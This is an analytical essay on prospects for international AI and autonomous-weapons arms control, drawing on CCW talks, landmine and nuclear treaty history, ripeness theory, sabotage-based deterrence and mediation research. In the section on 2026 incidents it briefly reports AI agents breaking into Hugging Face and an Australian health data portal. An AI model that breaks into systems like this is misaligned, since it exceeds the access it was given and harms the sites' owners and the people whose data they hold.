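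Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that they had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

The critics have the better argument on the main point. The experts must agree by consensus on the recommendation about legal form, so any state that refused to negotiate a treaty in 2026 can block a recommendation for one in 2028. The same American administration will still be in office when CCW members meet that November. But the supporters kept the question of legal form open, because the members did not agree to the United States' proposal to decide now that the text would be non-binding.

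The experts' work could still be useful if they write something precise. A rule that a human must check each target an AI identifies would change how some armies fight, even as a guideline, while another statement that humanitarian law applies would not. The 2027 sessions should give an early indication of which kind of text to expect, but the amendments of September 2026 are discouraging.

### Moving to a forum without a veto

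Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should consider a process outside the CCW. States could vote in the General Assembly to open negotiations, or a group of willing governments could hold their own conference.

The General Assembly has previously adopted a treaty that was blocked under a consensus rule. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. A few days later its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020, while the United States voted for it and signed it but never ratified it.

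On autonomous weapons, the Assembly's disarmament committee has voted for a resolution every year since 2023. The last three votes were as follows.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against | Abstained |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against | Abstained |

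The number of yes votes has barely changed, but the United States switched from yes to no after Trump returned to office. Israel, which abstained in 2024, also voted no in both later years. The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which states outside the CCW could attend. The 2026 text asks the CCW's own members to negotiate, so it doesn't open talks elsewhere. A yes vote commits a government to almost nothing, and some of the 163 states that voted yes would probably hesitate to join negotiations that the United States had refused to attend.

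The REAIM summits on military AI show that removing the veto does not by itself secure agreement. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the "call to action" at The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed the Seoul "blueprint" in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. No state could block these texts, and none was binding. The Dutch defence minister said in A Coruña that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their rivals.

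A credible plan to leave the CCW could change the bargaining inside it. At present, Russia can assume that if it blocks a mandate, there will be no treaty. If 100 states were ready to write one without it, blocking would leave the definitions to them, and Russia might prefer to take part. This happened to some extent with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States opposed CCW negotiations on them in 2006, but within months of Norway starting a separate process in February 2007, it wanted to negotiate in the CCW. It did not join the treaty that Norway's process produced.

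### Landmines and cluster munitions

The CCW's members tightened their rules on landmines in May 1996 but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Governments negotiated the treaty in Oslo under a rule that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it didn't get them. In Ottawa, 122 states signed the treaty. The Norwegian process on cluster munitions took 15 months from its first meeting to an agreed text in May 2008. Both treaties now have more than 100 members, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither.

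Some members of such treaties had used the banned weapons in war, although critics say the treaties bind only countries that did not need the weapons. Britain used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003 and then destroyed its stock. Angola and Cambodia, which had used landmines in long wars, joined the Ottawa treaty, whose members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines.

The treaties' effect on the conduct of non-members is harder to establish. The legal trade in landmines between states almost disappeared, and most governments outside the treaty stopped laying them for many years. The United States has not used them on any scale since 1991 and stopped making them in 1997. The political scientist Adam Bower argues that the treaty made the weapon disreputable even among states that refused to join. But the United States banned exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so some of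 the change must have had other causes.

Governments abandoned this restraint when they thought they needed the weapons. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022, and both armies have used cluster munitions there. The United States sent Ukraine cluster shells in 2023 and landmines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew from the Ottawa treaty in the winter of 2025 to 2026. So the objection is wrong about who joins, but largely right about how members and non-members behave when they expect a major war.

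Autonomous weapons would be a harder case than either. A deminer can dig up a mine and identify its maker, but an investigator may not be able to tell from a wrecked drone whether a person chose its last target. In November, experts and activists disagreed about whether anyone had ever used a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Some governments also have more to give up. Turkey and South Korea export drones and other advanced weapons, and joining a ban would affect existing products. The Guardian reports that both countries, along with Britain, France, Germany and Japan, prefer a non-binding text. If so, a treaty outside the CCW might begin without the middle-sized military powers whose membership would make it worth having.

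## Whether a crisis or a costly stalemate makes agreement possible

A treaty written outside the CCW would leave the United States, Russia and China free to stay away. They are more likely to accept limits if going without an agreement starts to harm them. Zartman's central idea in *Ripeness* (2000) is that governments settle when they can't get what they want by acting alone and the attempt has become painful. They then take up proposals that, he says, have usually been around for years. He argues that researchers spent too long looking for the right proposal and too little time asking when the parties would want one.

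### Pain and a way out

Zartman's ripe moment requires both a mutually hurting stalemate and a negotiated way out. The two sides needn't suffer equally or for the same reasons. Each has to think that the other is also willing to look for a solution, even if neither has a particular one in mind.

He takes one example from El Salvador. In November 1989 the rebels launched the largest offensive of the civil war and fought their way into the capital. They failed to bring down the government or start a popular uprising, and the army failed to crush them. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, later said this was when negotiation became a serious possibility.

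Whether the moment is ripe for negotiation depends more on what leaders believe than on their circumstances. It isn't ripe if two governments are stuck but don't realise it, and it may be if they believe they are stuck, even on flimsy evidence. A mediator can therefore sometimes ripen a conflict by persuading leaders of how much it is harming them. Leaders can also act on harm that hasn't happened yet. In South Africa between 1990 and 1994, both sides negotiated because they saw a catastrophe coming, not because of the number of people already killed. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for AI, since most of the harms governments fear from it are still in the future. But Zartman presents South Africa as a striking case, and he found little evidence on early settlements in general.

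Zartman describes the pain of a deadlock as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. In the earlier example of two governments that promise to limit their AI models, each got 1 if both broke the limit, and a government that kept the limit alone got 0. If the deadlock in which both break the limit becomes so painful that each gets −1, a government that expects the other to break the limit does better by keeping it. But each would still prefer the other to give way, so each has a reason to hold out a little longer.

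Zartman argues that ripeness is necessary for serious negotiations to begin, but not sufficient. Leaders may miss the opportunity, or lack the authority to get their own side to accept an agreement. Pain can also make a government more stubborn. When the United States put pressure on Iran to release the American hostages taken in 1979, Iranian leaders treated the pressure as proof that they were right to resist.

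A painful stalemate is also a poor basis for a lasting settlement. For that, the parties need what Zartman calls a *mutually enticing opportunity*, a future attractive enough to draw both of them out of the conflict. The 1994 ceasefire in Nagorno-Karabakh, one of his examples of an agreement reached without such an opportunity, ended in full-scale war in 2020. Zartman would like these opportunities to start talks too, but he found few cases in which they had. One was the opening of the Madrid peace talks on the Middle East.

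### Readiness by degrees

Dean Pruitt, an American social psychologist, reworked the theory so that it applies to each side separately and by degree. His *readiness theory* has two parts, motivation and optimism. Motivation is how much a side wants to end the conflict, which depends on how much the conflict hurts it and whether it still expects to win. Optimism is how strongly it expects negotiations to produce an acceptable result. (This differs from the mutual optimism about winning a race, which makes agreement harder.) A side needs some of each, but more of one can make up for less of the other.

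One way to picture this is to score motivation and optimism from 0 to 1 and assume that a government negotiates seriously if their product is at least 0.25. A government with a motivation of 0.5 then needs an optimism of at least 0.5, while a desperate one with a motivation of 0.9 needs only about 0.28.

Two governments can also differ in readiness. If Beijing were fairly ready to negotiate and Washington hardly at all, Zartman's theory would imply only that the moment wasn't ripe. Pruitt's would suggest trying to make Washington readier, or that Beijing might offer a concession to bring it into talks. Governments in a comfortable stalemate usually prefer to wait. According to Zartman, Pruitt describes a ready party as one that would rather give up a lot now for substantial concessions than wait in the hope of getting them for nothing.

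### Recognising a ripe moment in advance

In 1994 Marieke Kleiboer, a Dutch political scientist, questioned whether ripeness was a useful idea. An analyst can judge whether the moment was ripe by whether the talks succeeded. Used this way, the theory can never be proved wrong, and it is of little help to a diplomat deciding whether to call a meeting.

Zartman replies that ripeness is defined separately from its results. A researcher can look beforehand for leaders who talk about pain and deadlock, for casualties and other costs that support what they say, and for signs that the leaders think a deal is possible. If all of these are present, the moment is ripe even if nobody uses it. He doesn't claim the theory can predict when such a moment will come.

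This answers the charge of circularity in principle, but two problems remain. Leaders have reasons to hide their pain from an opponent, so much of the best evidence comes from memoirs. Zartman also sets aside negotiations that are not "serious" or "sincere", and admits that it's hard to tell at the outset which ones are. A defender of the theory could dismiss as insincere any talks that began without a painful stalemate.

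Statistical studies partly support the theory. David Mason and Patrick Fett (1996), in *How Civil Wars End*, compared civil wars fought between 1945 and 1992 and found that the strongest predictors of a negotiated settlement were the length of the war and the size of the government's army. A long war is a reasonable sign that neither side can win quickly, but it is weak evidence that the sides are in pain, since a war can drag on because both find it bearable. Barbara Walter (2002), in *Committing to Peace*, separated the decision to open talks from the later decision to carry out a settlement. A military stalemate helped to explain why talks opened but not why settlements were carried out, which fits Zartman's view that pain starts negotiations without finishing them.

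The theory is harder to test on disputes between states. Michael Greig's *Moments of Opportunity* (2001) studies attempts to mediate between enduring rivals, pairs of states that clash repeatedly over many years. Such data leave out the years in which nobody tried to mediate, so they can help explain why some attempts do better than others, but not whether talks need a ripe moment. Philip Schrodt, Ömür Yilmaz and Deborah Gerner (2003) turned news reports on conflicts in the Middle East, the Balkans and West Africa into counts of hostile and cooperative acts, then looked for hurting stalemates in the counts. These can show that fighting has levelled off, but not whether leaders feel trapped. Nearly all of this research concerns parties that are already fighting, unlike the United States and China.

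### Three nuclear negotiations

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because Washington and Moscow were racing to build them and never went to war with each other. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that states first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss inspections.

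Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union thought it needed a deal on atomic weapons in 1946. The United States had a monopoly that many Americans expected to last for years. Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, so the Baruch Plan asked him to stop just as he was catching up, and to trust the United States to disarm later. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Stalin would probably have refused inspectors whatever the military balance, so the American monopoly was not the only reason the plan failed.

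The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments and showed them how slowly they communicated. American officials needed about half a day to receive and translate one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters, and Khrushchev had his final acceptance read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, a pair of teleprinter links between the capitals. People had suggested one before the crisis, as Zartman's account of old proposals would predict.

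The United States still had more than seven times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, so the hotline didn't require parity, and neither side had to give up a weapon. The crisis also helped to produce the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. But Soviet leaders also concluded from the crisis that they should never be so far behind again, and they built missiles rapidly for the rest of the decade.

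By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, the Soviet Union had about as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States. Both governments also faced a costly race to build missile defences, which the other side could defeat by building more missiles. In 1972 they limited those defences by treaty and froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

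The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits where they were roughly equal, but they did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had just begun to put several on one missile, the Soviet Union had not yet done so, and the American lead looked worth keeping. The number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

| Negotiation | Balance | Cost of having no deal | Result |
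|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | Acceptable to both | Nothing |
| Hotline, 1963 | Large American lead | Both had just risked nuclear war | A direct line |
| SALT, 1969 to 1972 | Near parity in missiles | A race that neither expected to win | Limits on launchers and defences |

Negotiators also deliberately tried to make deadlock worse for the other side. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that in March 1972 President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger discussed a crash programme to build missile submarines, so that the Soviets would agree to include submarine missiles in the talks. This tactic can leave both sides with more weapons than they would otherwise have built. Perkovich notes that the MX missile began as a bargaining chip and then stayed in service for twenty years. Senator Stuart Symington complained that the government was using SALT to get more money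 for arms out of Congress.

Richard Perle, an official in the Reagan administration, said that arms control agreements were hardest to get when they would be most useful. Perkovich thinks this is incomplete, because working on restraint can itself improve relations. The hotline doesn't fit either view well, since it was useful and the crisis made it easier to get. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of parity from the effects of everything else that changed between 1946 and 1969, including the satellites that made it possible to count missiles.

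Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a similar sequence. The United States first tried to lock in its nuclear lead, then lost much of it, and turned to arms control with the Soviet Union once their competition had made deterrence unstable. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out what they want from the technology, and that confidence-building measures are more realistic for now.

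### What Washington and Beijing say about the cost

Bessent's explanation of why the United States could talk to China about AI was almost the opposite of Zartman's account of why parties negotiate. In Beijing in May, he said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead" and doubted that they would be the same if China were as far ahead, according to Avcioglu's *US can hold AI talks with China* (2026). His explanation did not depend on the United States needing the talks. In June he said that America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead, according to Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

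Trump has been blunter, telling reporters on 13 September that "negative forces" were exaggerating the risks, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he also thought winning would itself help to deal with the risks. On the day he received Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026).

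Two days later Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and compared warnings about AI to other supposed hoaxes, including climate change. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* quotes him making the same point on 29 September: "Why would I want to do anything?"

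Some of this is probably bargaining. But Trump said it against the advice of several heads of American AI companies, and he repeated it when he had no obvious reason to bluff, so it is reasonable to think he believes most of it.

Bessent speaks differently when he describes the dialogue itself. A few days before he met He Lifeng in September, he was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). In November he said that the two countries would have to manage new kinds of risk as the technology advanced (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

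Chinese leaders more often present the lack of coordination as dangerous. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "grey rhino", a large and visible danger that people ignore. In Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to coordinate against safety risks, Global Times reported. China gives up little by making such statements, because a slower race would help the country that is behind.

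| Sign of a ripe moment | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders say the present course hurts | Trump mostly denies it, while Bessent accepts that some risks are shared | Leaders warn of the danger but describe it as a future one |
| Leaders say they can't win | Trump says the United States is winning | No sign of it, and heavy investment in Chinese chips |
| Leaders think a deal is possible | On testing methods and incidents, but not on limits | On coordination, with a larger role for the UN |

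Under Zartman's test, the moment was therefore not ripe in November 2026. The second row is the main obstacle because neither government talks as if it were trapped, though both can see some sort of way out.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In mid-September, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. Several smaller incidents had already occurred, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and an Australian health data portal. Claude Mythos, Anthropic's flaw-finding model, had caused alarm in the spring without any break-in.

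Officials' public statements changed first. In May, Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, a natural response to a model like Mythos. By November, Trump had gone from resisting guardrails to promising joint ones, though he had vowed to oppose global regulation just a day before making that promise.

Mint reported that OpenAI halted the release of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model. The halt is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but OpenAI can reverse it at any time.

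The American government mostly left the matter to the companies. On 29 September Trump and a group of technology executives signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal and external reviews of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On the same day Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. The US-China incident channel is the only international result that clearly matches the incidents, but its timing is weak evidence that they led to it, because the two governments had agreed to hold talks in May, before the agents broke into anything.

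These incidents should also do more for domestic regulation than for diplomacy, because OpenAI is an American company and an agreement with China would not have kept its agents out of Hugging Face. The United States could have responded with a law of its own, but Trump gives competition with China as his reason for not passing one. If he came to see unsafe American models as one of the harms of the race, a deal that let both countries regulate their companies would be worth more to him. In his statements, he instead treats the race as a reason to accept the risk.

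How much an incident raises a leader's estimate of the risk also depends on what that estimate was before. In the illustrative race described earlier, a deal became possible once both sides put the risk of disaster above about 9%. Suppose that an incident is twice as likely to happen in a world heading for disaster as in one that isn't. A president who began at 5% should then move to about 9.5%, which is just enough for a deal. One who began at 1% should move only to 2%, and would need evidence about ten times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one to reach 9%. The same break-in can therefore reasonably alarm the head of an AI company but not a president who started with a much lower estimate.

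### A race with a winner, and a lesson that may come late

By 1969, neither superpower could win a nuclear war, however many missiles it added. Trump expects the AI race to have a winner and no "second place". As long as both governments think they might win, they are not in a stalemate in Zartman's sense, even if the race harms them.

Near-equality in missiles made SALT easier because a few hundred more would not have been decisive. But if one breakthrough in AI would be decisive, two governments that are nearly level have the most reason to hurry. A narrower American lead would therefore help the talks only if leaders also stopped believing that one breakthrough could decide the competition. They might do so if the other side could match each new model's advantage within months, as has happened in much of the competition so far.

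The other difficulty is that an AI disaster might not leave anyone in a position to negotiate. After the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments were still there to install a hotline. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a warning serious enough to change the minds of both governments in AI talks, and a 5% chance of an irreversible disaster. The disaster would come first about one time in three. These figures are invented, but waiting for a crisis would be reckless unless the chance of disaster is tiny.

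A serious warning would not necessarily bring the two sides together either. After the Cuban missile crisis, each government could see that it had nearly started a war itself. If a Chinese AI agent shut down an American hospital, many Americans would conclude that China was dangerous and that the United States should move faster. American chip controls could have a similar effect. They make the race harder for China but not for the United States, and China has responded by investing more in its own chips. Like the Iranian leaders, it may treat the pressure as a reason to hold out.

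McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests borrowing a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. One side makes a small concession without being asked, invites the other to match it, and then repeats the process with a larger one. This doesn't depend on a crisis, so governments could start during a comfortable stalemate. However, someone has to go first, and Trump is unlikely to do so because he believes a leader should not open up.

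### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose discouraging the race through a form of deterrence they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. If one state tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to bombing. A state that expects this has less to gain from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already roughly in this position, and want them to make it more stable by communicating clearly about what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and letting others verify more of what they do.

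In the illustrative race, with a 5% risk of disaster, A and B needed a combined 104 to accept a deal, but a deal offered only 91. If both now expect that sabotage would destroy the prize 12% of the time, they need only about 90, which opens a zone of agreement. A modest threat of sabotage could therefore be enough, provided that it doesn't also raise the risk of war.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, objected to comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice. Under MAIM, a government would have to attack first, in peacetime, because it thought that a rival was about to succeed. Jason Ross Arnold, an American political scientist, argued that the government could easily be wrong about that. A rival might make a software breakthrough that satellites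 could not detect, while a large new data centre might only be serving customers. Missing the breakthrough would let the rival win, and attacking the data centre could start a war over a commercial service.

Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that deterrence has never needed perfect information or exact red lines. That is true, but nuclear deterrence could work despite some ambiguity because neither side had to act until missiles were in the air. A government that fears losing an AI race within months has to act on much weaker evidence. Its rival, expecting sabotage, has a reason to hide its work and spread it across more sites, which would also make a later agreement harder to verify.

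MAIM also puts pressure on leaders to agree only if they believe the threat. When Bessent explains why he talks to Beijing, he mentions criminals, accidents and misunderstandings, but not Chinese attacks on American data centres. If either government began to expect attacks on its data centres, it would also find it harder to believe the other when it called on the incident channel to say that a break-in had been an accident.

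## What a third party can change

An American official who doubts Beijing's explanation of a break-in might believe the same explanation from a British or Singaporean investigator. Third parties have often helped hostile governments in this way. Zartman and Touval (1985) divided a mediator's work into three tasks: carrying messages, drafting proposals, and adding the mediator's own rewards or penalties. Each task changes a different part of the bargaining problem.

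| Task | What it can change | What the third party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying messages | What each side expects to have without a deal | Access to both sides, and usually some knowledge they lack |
| Drafting proposals | The deals on the table, and the cost of verifying them | Technical skill, and both sides' willingness to read the draft |
| Rewards or penalties | The value of a deal, or of going without one | Money, technology, markets or force |

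In the illustrative race with a 5% risk of disaster, a deal was worth 91, but A and B together needed 104, partly because of mutual optimism. A messenger who lowered their estimated chances of winning from a total of 1.2 to 1 would reduce what they needed to 85, making a deal possible. A drafter who found a free way to verify compliance would raise the value of the deal to 97, which is still too little at a 5% risk but would be enough at 8%. A third party that relied on rewards would have to add at least 13, or 13% of the value of winning the race, which is more than any outsider has to give if the prize is anything like what Trump thinks it is.

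### Whom governments believe

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to prevent a war with Britain. He sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, privately, in Spanish, that the British would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight."

Kydd (2002) argued in *Which Side Are You On?*, a working paper published as an article in 2003, that Galtieri had some reason for his doubts. Haig sympathised with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to withdraw even if the British were bluffing, so Galtieri could learn very little from his warning.

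A neutral mediator also has trouble being believed. If she only wants to prevent a war, she will tell each side that the other is ready to fight, whether or not it is true, because both will then ask for less. Each side can work this out and ignore her. But a mediator who shares a government's aims would tell it to hold firm if she thought its opponent was bluffing, so the government can believe her when she tells it to back down.

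Kydd's contrasting case is Kosovo. In June 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to accept a deal only slightly better than one he had already rejected. Russia was known to favour Serbia, so Milosevic could believe its warning that NATO was preparing to invade. But NATO had been bombing Serbia for more than two months, so it's hard to say how much the envoy's sympathies mattered.

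In AI talks, the equivalent warning is that the other side is closer to a breakthrough than you think. If Kydd is right, a UN official known to want a slower race could not convince Trump that China was that close. A British government that wanted the United States to stay ahead would have a better chance, because it would be willing to say China was far behind if it believed so. Any similar warning to Beijing would have to come from a government friendly to China.

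Other research is less favourable to biased mediators. Robert Rauchhaus's *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* finds, both in a model and in data on past conflicts, that impartial mediators generally do better. Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* finds that mediators who try to convince two sides that they can trust each other to cooperate need moderate views on the dispute, or a reputation for honesty that they want to keep. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, argues that democracies make more credible mediators because their journalists are more likely to expose a lie.

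Governments sometimes accept a mediator they consider unfair. Zartman and Touval describe how, in the conflict over white rule in Rhodesia, each side claimed that Britain and the United States favoured the other. Both accepted the mediation anyway because neither felt able to win by fighting. The American and Chinese governments each still think they might win the AI race, so they have less reason to accept a mediator they distrust.

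### Where the mediator's knowledge comes from

Kydd assumed that the mediator already knew something about how far each side would go. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, asked how the mediator would learn this.

Suppose, to adapt their example, that two states dispute territory worth 100. A has a 40% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost it 10. War would cost B either 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only B knows which. If A demands 50, B accepts in either case. If A demands 90, B accepts only if war would cost it 50. Otherwise they fight, and fighting is worth 30 to A. The larger demand brings A 60 on average, compared with 50 for the smaller one, so A makes the larger demand and accepts an even chance of war.

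B can't solve this by telling A what war would cost, because B would claim 10 even if the true cost were 50. B has the same reason to lie to a mediator. Fey and Ramsay prove that in this kind of dispute, a mediator can improve on direct talks only if she has information that didn't come from the two sides. This is true even if she favors one side, and no matter how often she travels between them.

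In 1990, the United States sent Robert Gates to calm a crisis between India and Pakistan. He used American intelligence and war games to argue to each government that it would not benefit from a war.

The proof covers secrets about a government's own costs and determination, but a secret lead in AI also affects the rival's chance of winning. In some models of hidden strength, a mediator can reduce the risk of war by hearing each side in confidence and recommending terms that don't reveal what either has told her. So a mediator without an intelligence service might still help in AI talks, but both governments would have to trust her with secrets they hide from each other.

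### The record in armed crises

Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) compared three styles of mediation in international crises between 1918 and 2001: facilitation, formulation and manipulation, which roughly match Zartman and Touval's three tasks. Manipulation, which uses rewards and penalties, did most to produce formal agreements and end the immediate crisis, followed by formulation and then facilitation. But facilitation did most to reduce tension afterwards, while formulation didn't reduce it at all, according to Druckman and Waters (2006), in *Research Digest*. Outside pressure to sign can get in the way of learning what the other side can accept. These rankings don't show how much difference a mediator makes.

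*Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combines the historical record with experiments in which people negotiated in simulated crises. In the experiments, mediation made agreement more likely, shortened the crises, and made participants more satisfied with the outcome.

Studies agree less on whether information alone is enough. An earlier analysis of 688 disputes between states had found that mediation promotes peaceful settlement. When Fey and Ramsay separated mediators who only passed on information from the rest, they found that those without their own source of information had no significant effect. Rauchhaus, however, found that mediation aimed at filling gaps in what the sides know about each other works better than coercion. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020) links mediation success in civil wars from 1989 to 2005 to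 how well mediators knew the parties and earlier mediation attempts. The results are compatible if success depends on whether the mediator knows something useful.

Mediated conflicts are less likely to recur in the first few years but more likely to do so in the long run, according to Pospieszna and Schneider's (2011) summary of Beardsley (2008). Beardsley's paper, *Agreement without peace?*, argued that a mediator can create artificial incentives to sign, which fade as the mediator's influence wanes and the parties' demands change. In his later book *The Mediation Dilemma*, Beardsley found that lasting peace was harder to achieve when mediators used heavy leverage or when several took part.

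All these comparisons depend on which disputes get mediated. *Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley 2006) uses the 1978 Camp David talks as an example. President Jimmy Carter received much of the credit for peace between Egypt and Israel, but Egyptian president Anwar Sadat had taken the risk of visiting Jerusalem the year before. Mediators who choose promising cases will look more effective than they are. Some parties also accept mediation only to stall, which makes mediators look less effective. After allowing for both, Beardsley still concluded that mediation helps.

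The ranking of mediation styles probably doesn't apply well to AI, because manipulation usually requires a mediator who can reward or threaten the parties, and few mediators can do either to the United States or China. An AI race also has no fighting to stop, so a mediator can't offer the immediate relief of a ceasefire. The finding about durability is more relevant, because if a third party secures a signature by offering investment or chips, a new model could change both sides' calculations within months, long before a peace settlement would normally come under strain.

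### The nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1963

The nuclear test ban is a closer comparison, because its main parties were two superpowers competing in a technology. In March 1954 an American test showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and a month later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The main technical obstacle was inspection. The United States wanted to send inspectors to find out whether a tremor in the Soviet Union was an earthquake or an underground test, but Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies.

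In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each alliance, met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed on a network, made up of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, that could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the sites of unclear events. The day after the conference ended, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and suspend American tests for a year. Talks began on 31 October, and by early November the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped testing.

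The scientists weren't neutral, but they could check each other's physics, and they gave their governments a shared view of what verification would involve. But in January 1959 the Americans presented data from new underground tests in Nevada suggesting that the network would confuse more explosions with earthquakes than the scientists had thought. An American physicist also worked out that a large cavern could muffle a blast. Soviet officials suspected that the Americans were reopening a settled question. Experts who agree on how to test AI models for dangerous abilities could have the same problem once someone finds a way for a model to hide those abilities.

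Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, was only partly a third party, because Britain had its own bomb and a seat at the talks. Britain also depended on American nuclear help, so he had little to threaten anyone with. In Moscow in early 1959 he suggested a fixed number of inspections a year, so that the two sides wouldn't have to agree on which tremors justified a visit. Khrushchev took up the idea, and the argument moved from whether to allow inspections to how many. By early 1963 the United States had come down to seven a year, while the Soviet Union offered two or three.

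Eight states outside the two alliances joined the disarmament talks in Geneva in March 1962: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. A month later they proposed that existing national stations should send their data to an international commission of scientists. A state where an unclear event occurred could invite the commission to visit, but the proposal was vague about whether the state had to. Both superpowers accepted the text as a basis for discussion but interpreted it differently. The ambiguity helped keep the talks going, but it didn't settle the inspection question. In September, American and Soviet scientists at one of the unofficial Pugwash conferences suggested sealed automatic stations that would need no foreign staff. By December Khrushchev had offered to accept three of them on Soviet territory.

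In March 1963 Macmillan wrote to President John F. Kennedy to urge another attempt, and in April the two leaders sent Khrushchev a joint letter that led to talks in Moscow. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, similar to one the United States had first offered in 1959. Each side could monitor such a ban from outside the other's territory, so they no longer needed to agree on inspections. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text in 11 days, without the eight neutral states, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

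No third party made the superpowers want a treaty. Public fear of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis probably did more to persuade them. Macmillan's quota and the neutral states' commission were both meant for a complete ban, which nobody signed in 1963. But after years of technical argument, the negotiators knew which part of a ban was difficult to verify and could leave it out. Macmillan's influence on Kennedy is consistent with Kydd's argument, because a close ally had less reason than a neutral to want a deal that weakened the United States. The treaty was fairly shallow, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all underground.

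### Neutral hosts and middle powers

Switzerland is an experienced host. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in 2024 and tariffs in 2025, and a Swiss ambassador presided over the autonomous weapons conference in November 2026. A good venue makes it easier to meet discreetly, but it doesn't supply an agenda, as the 2024 meeting showed.

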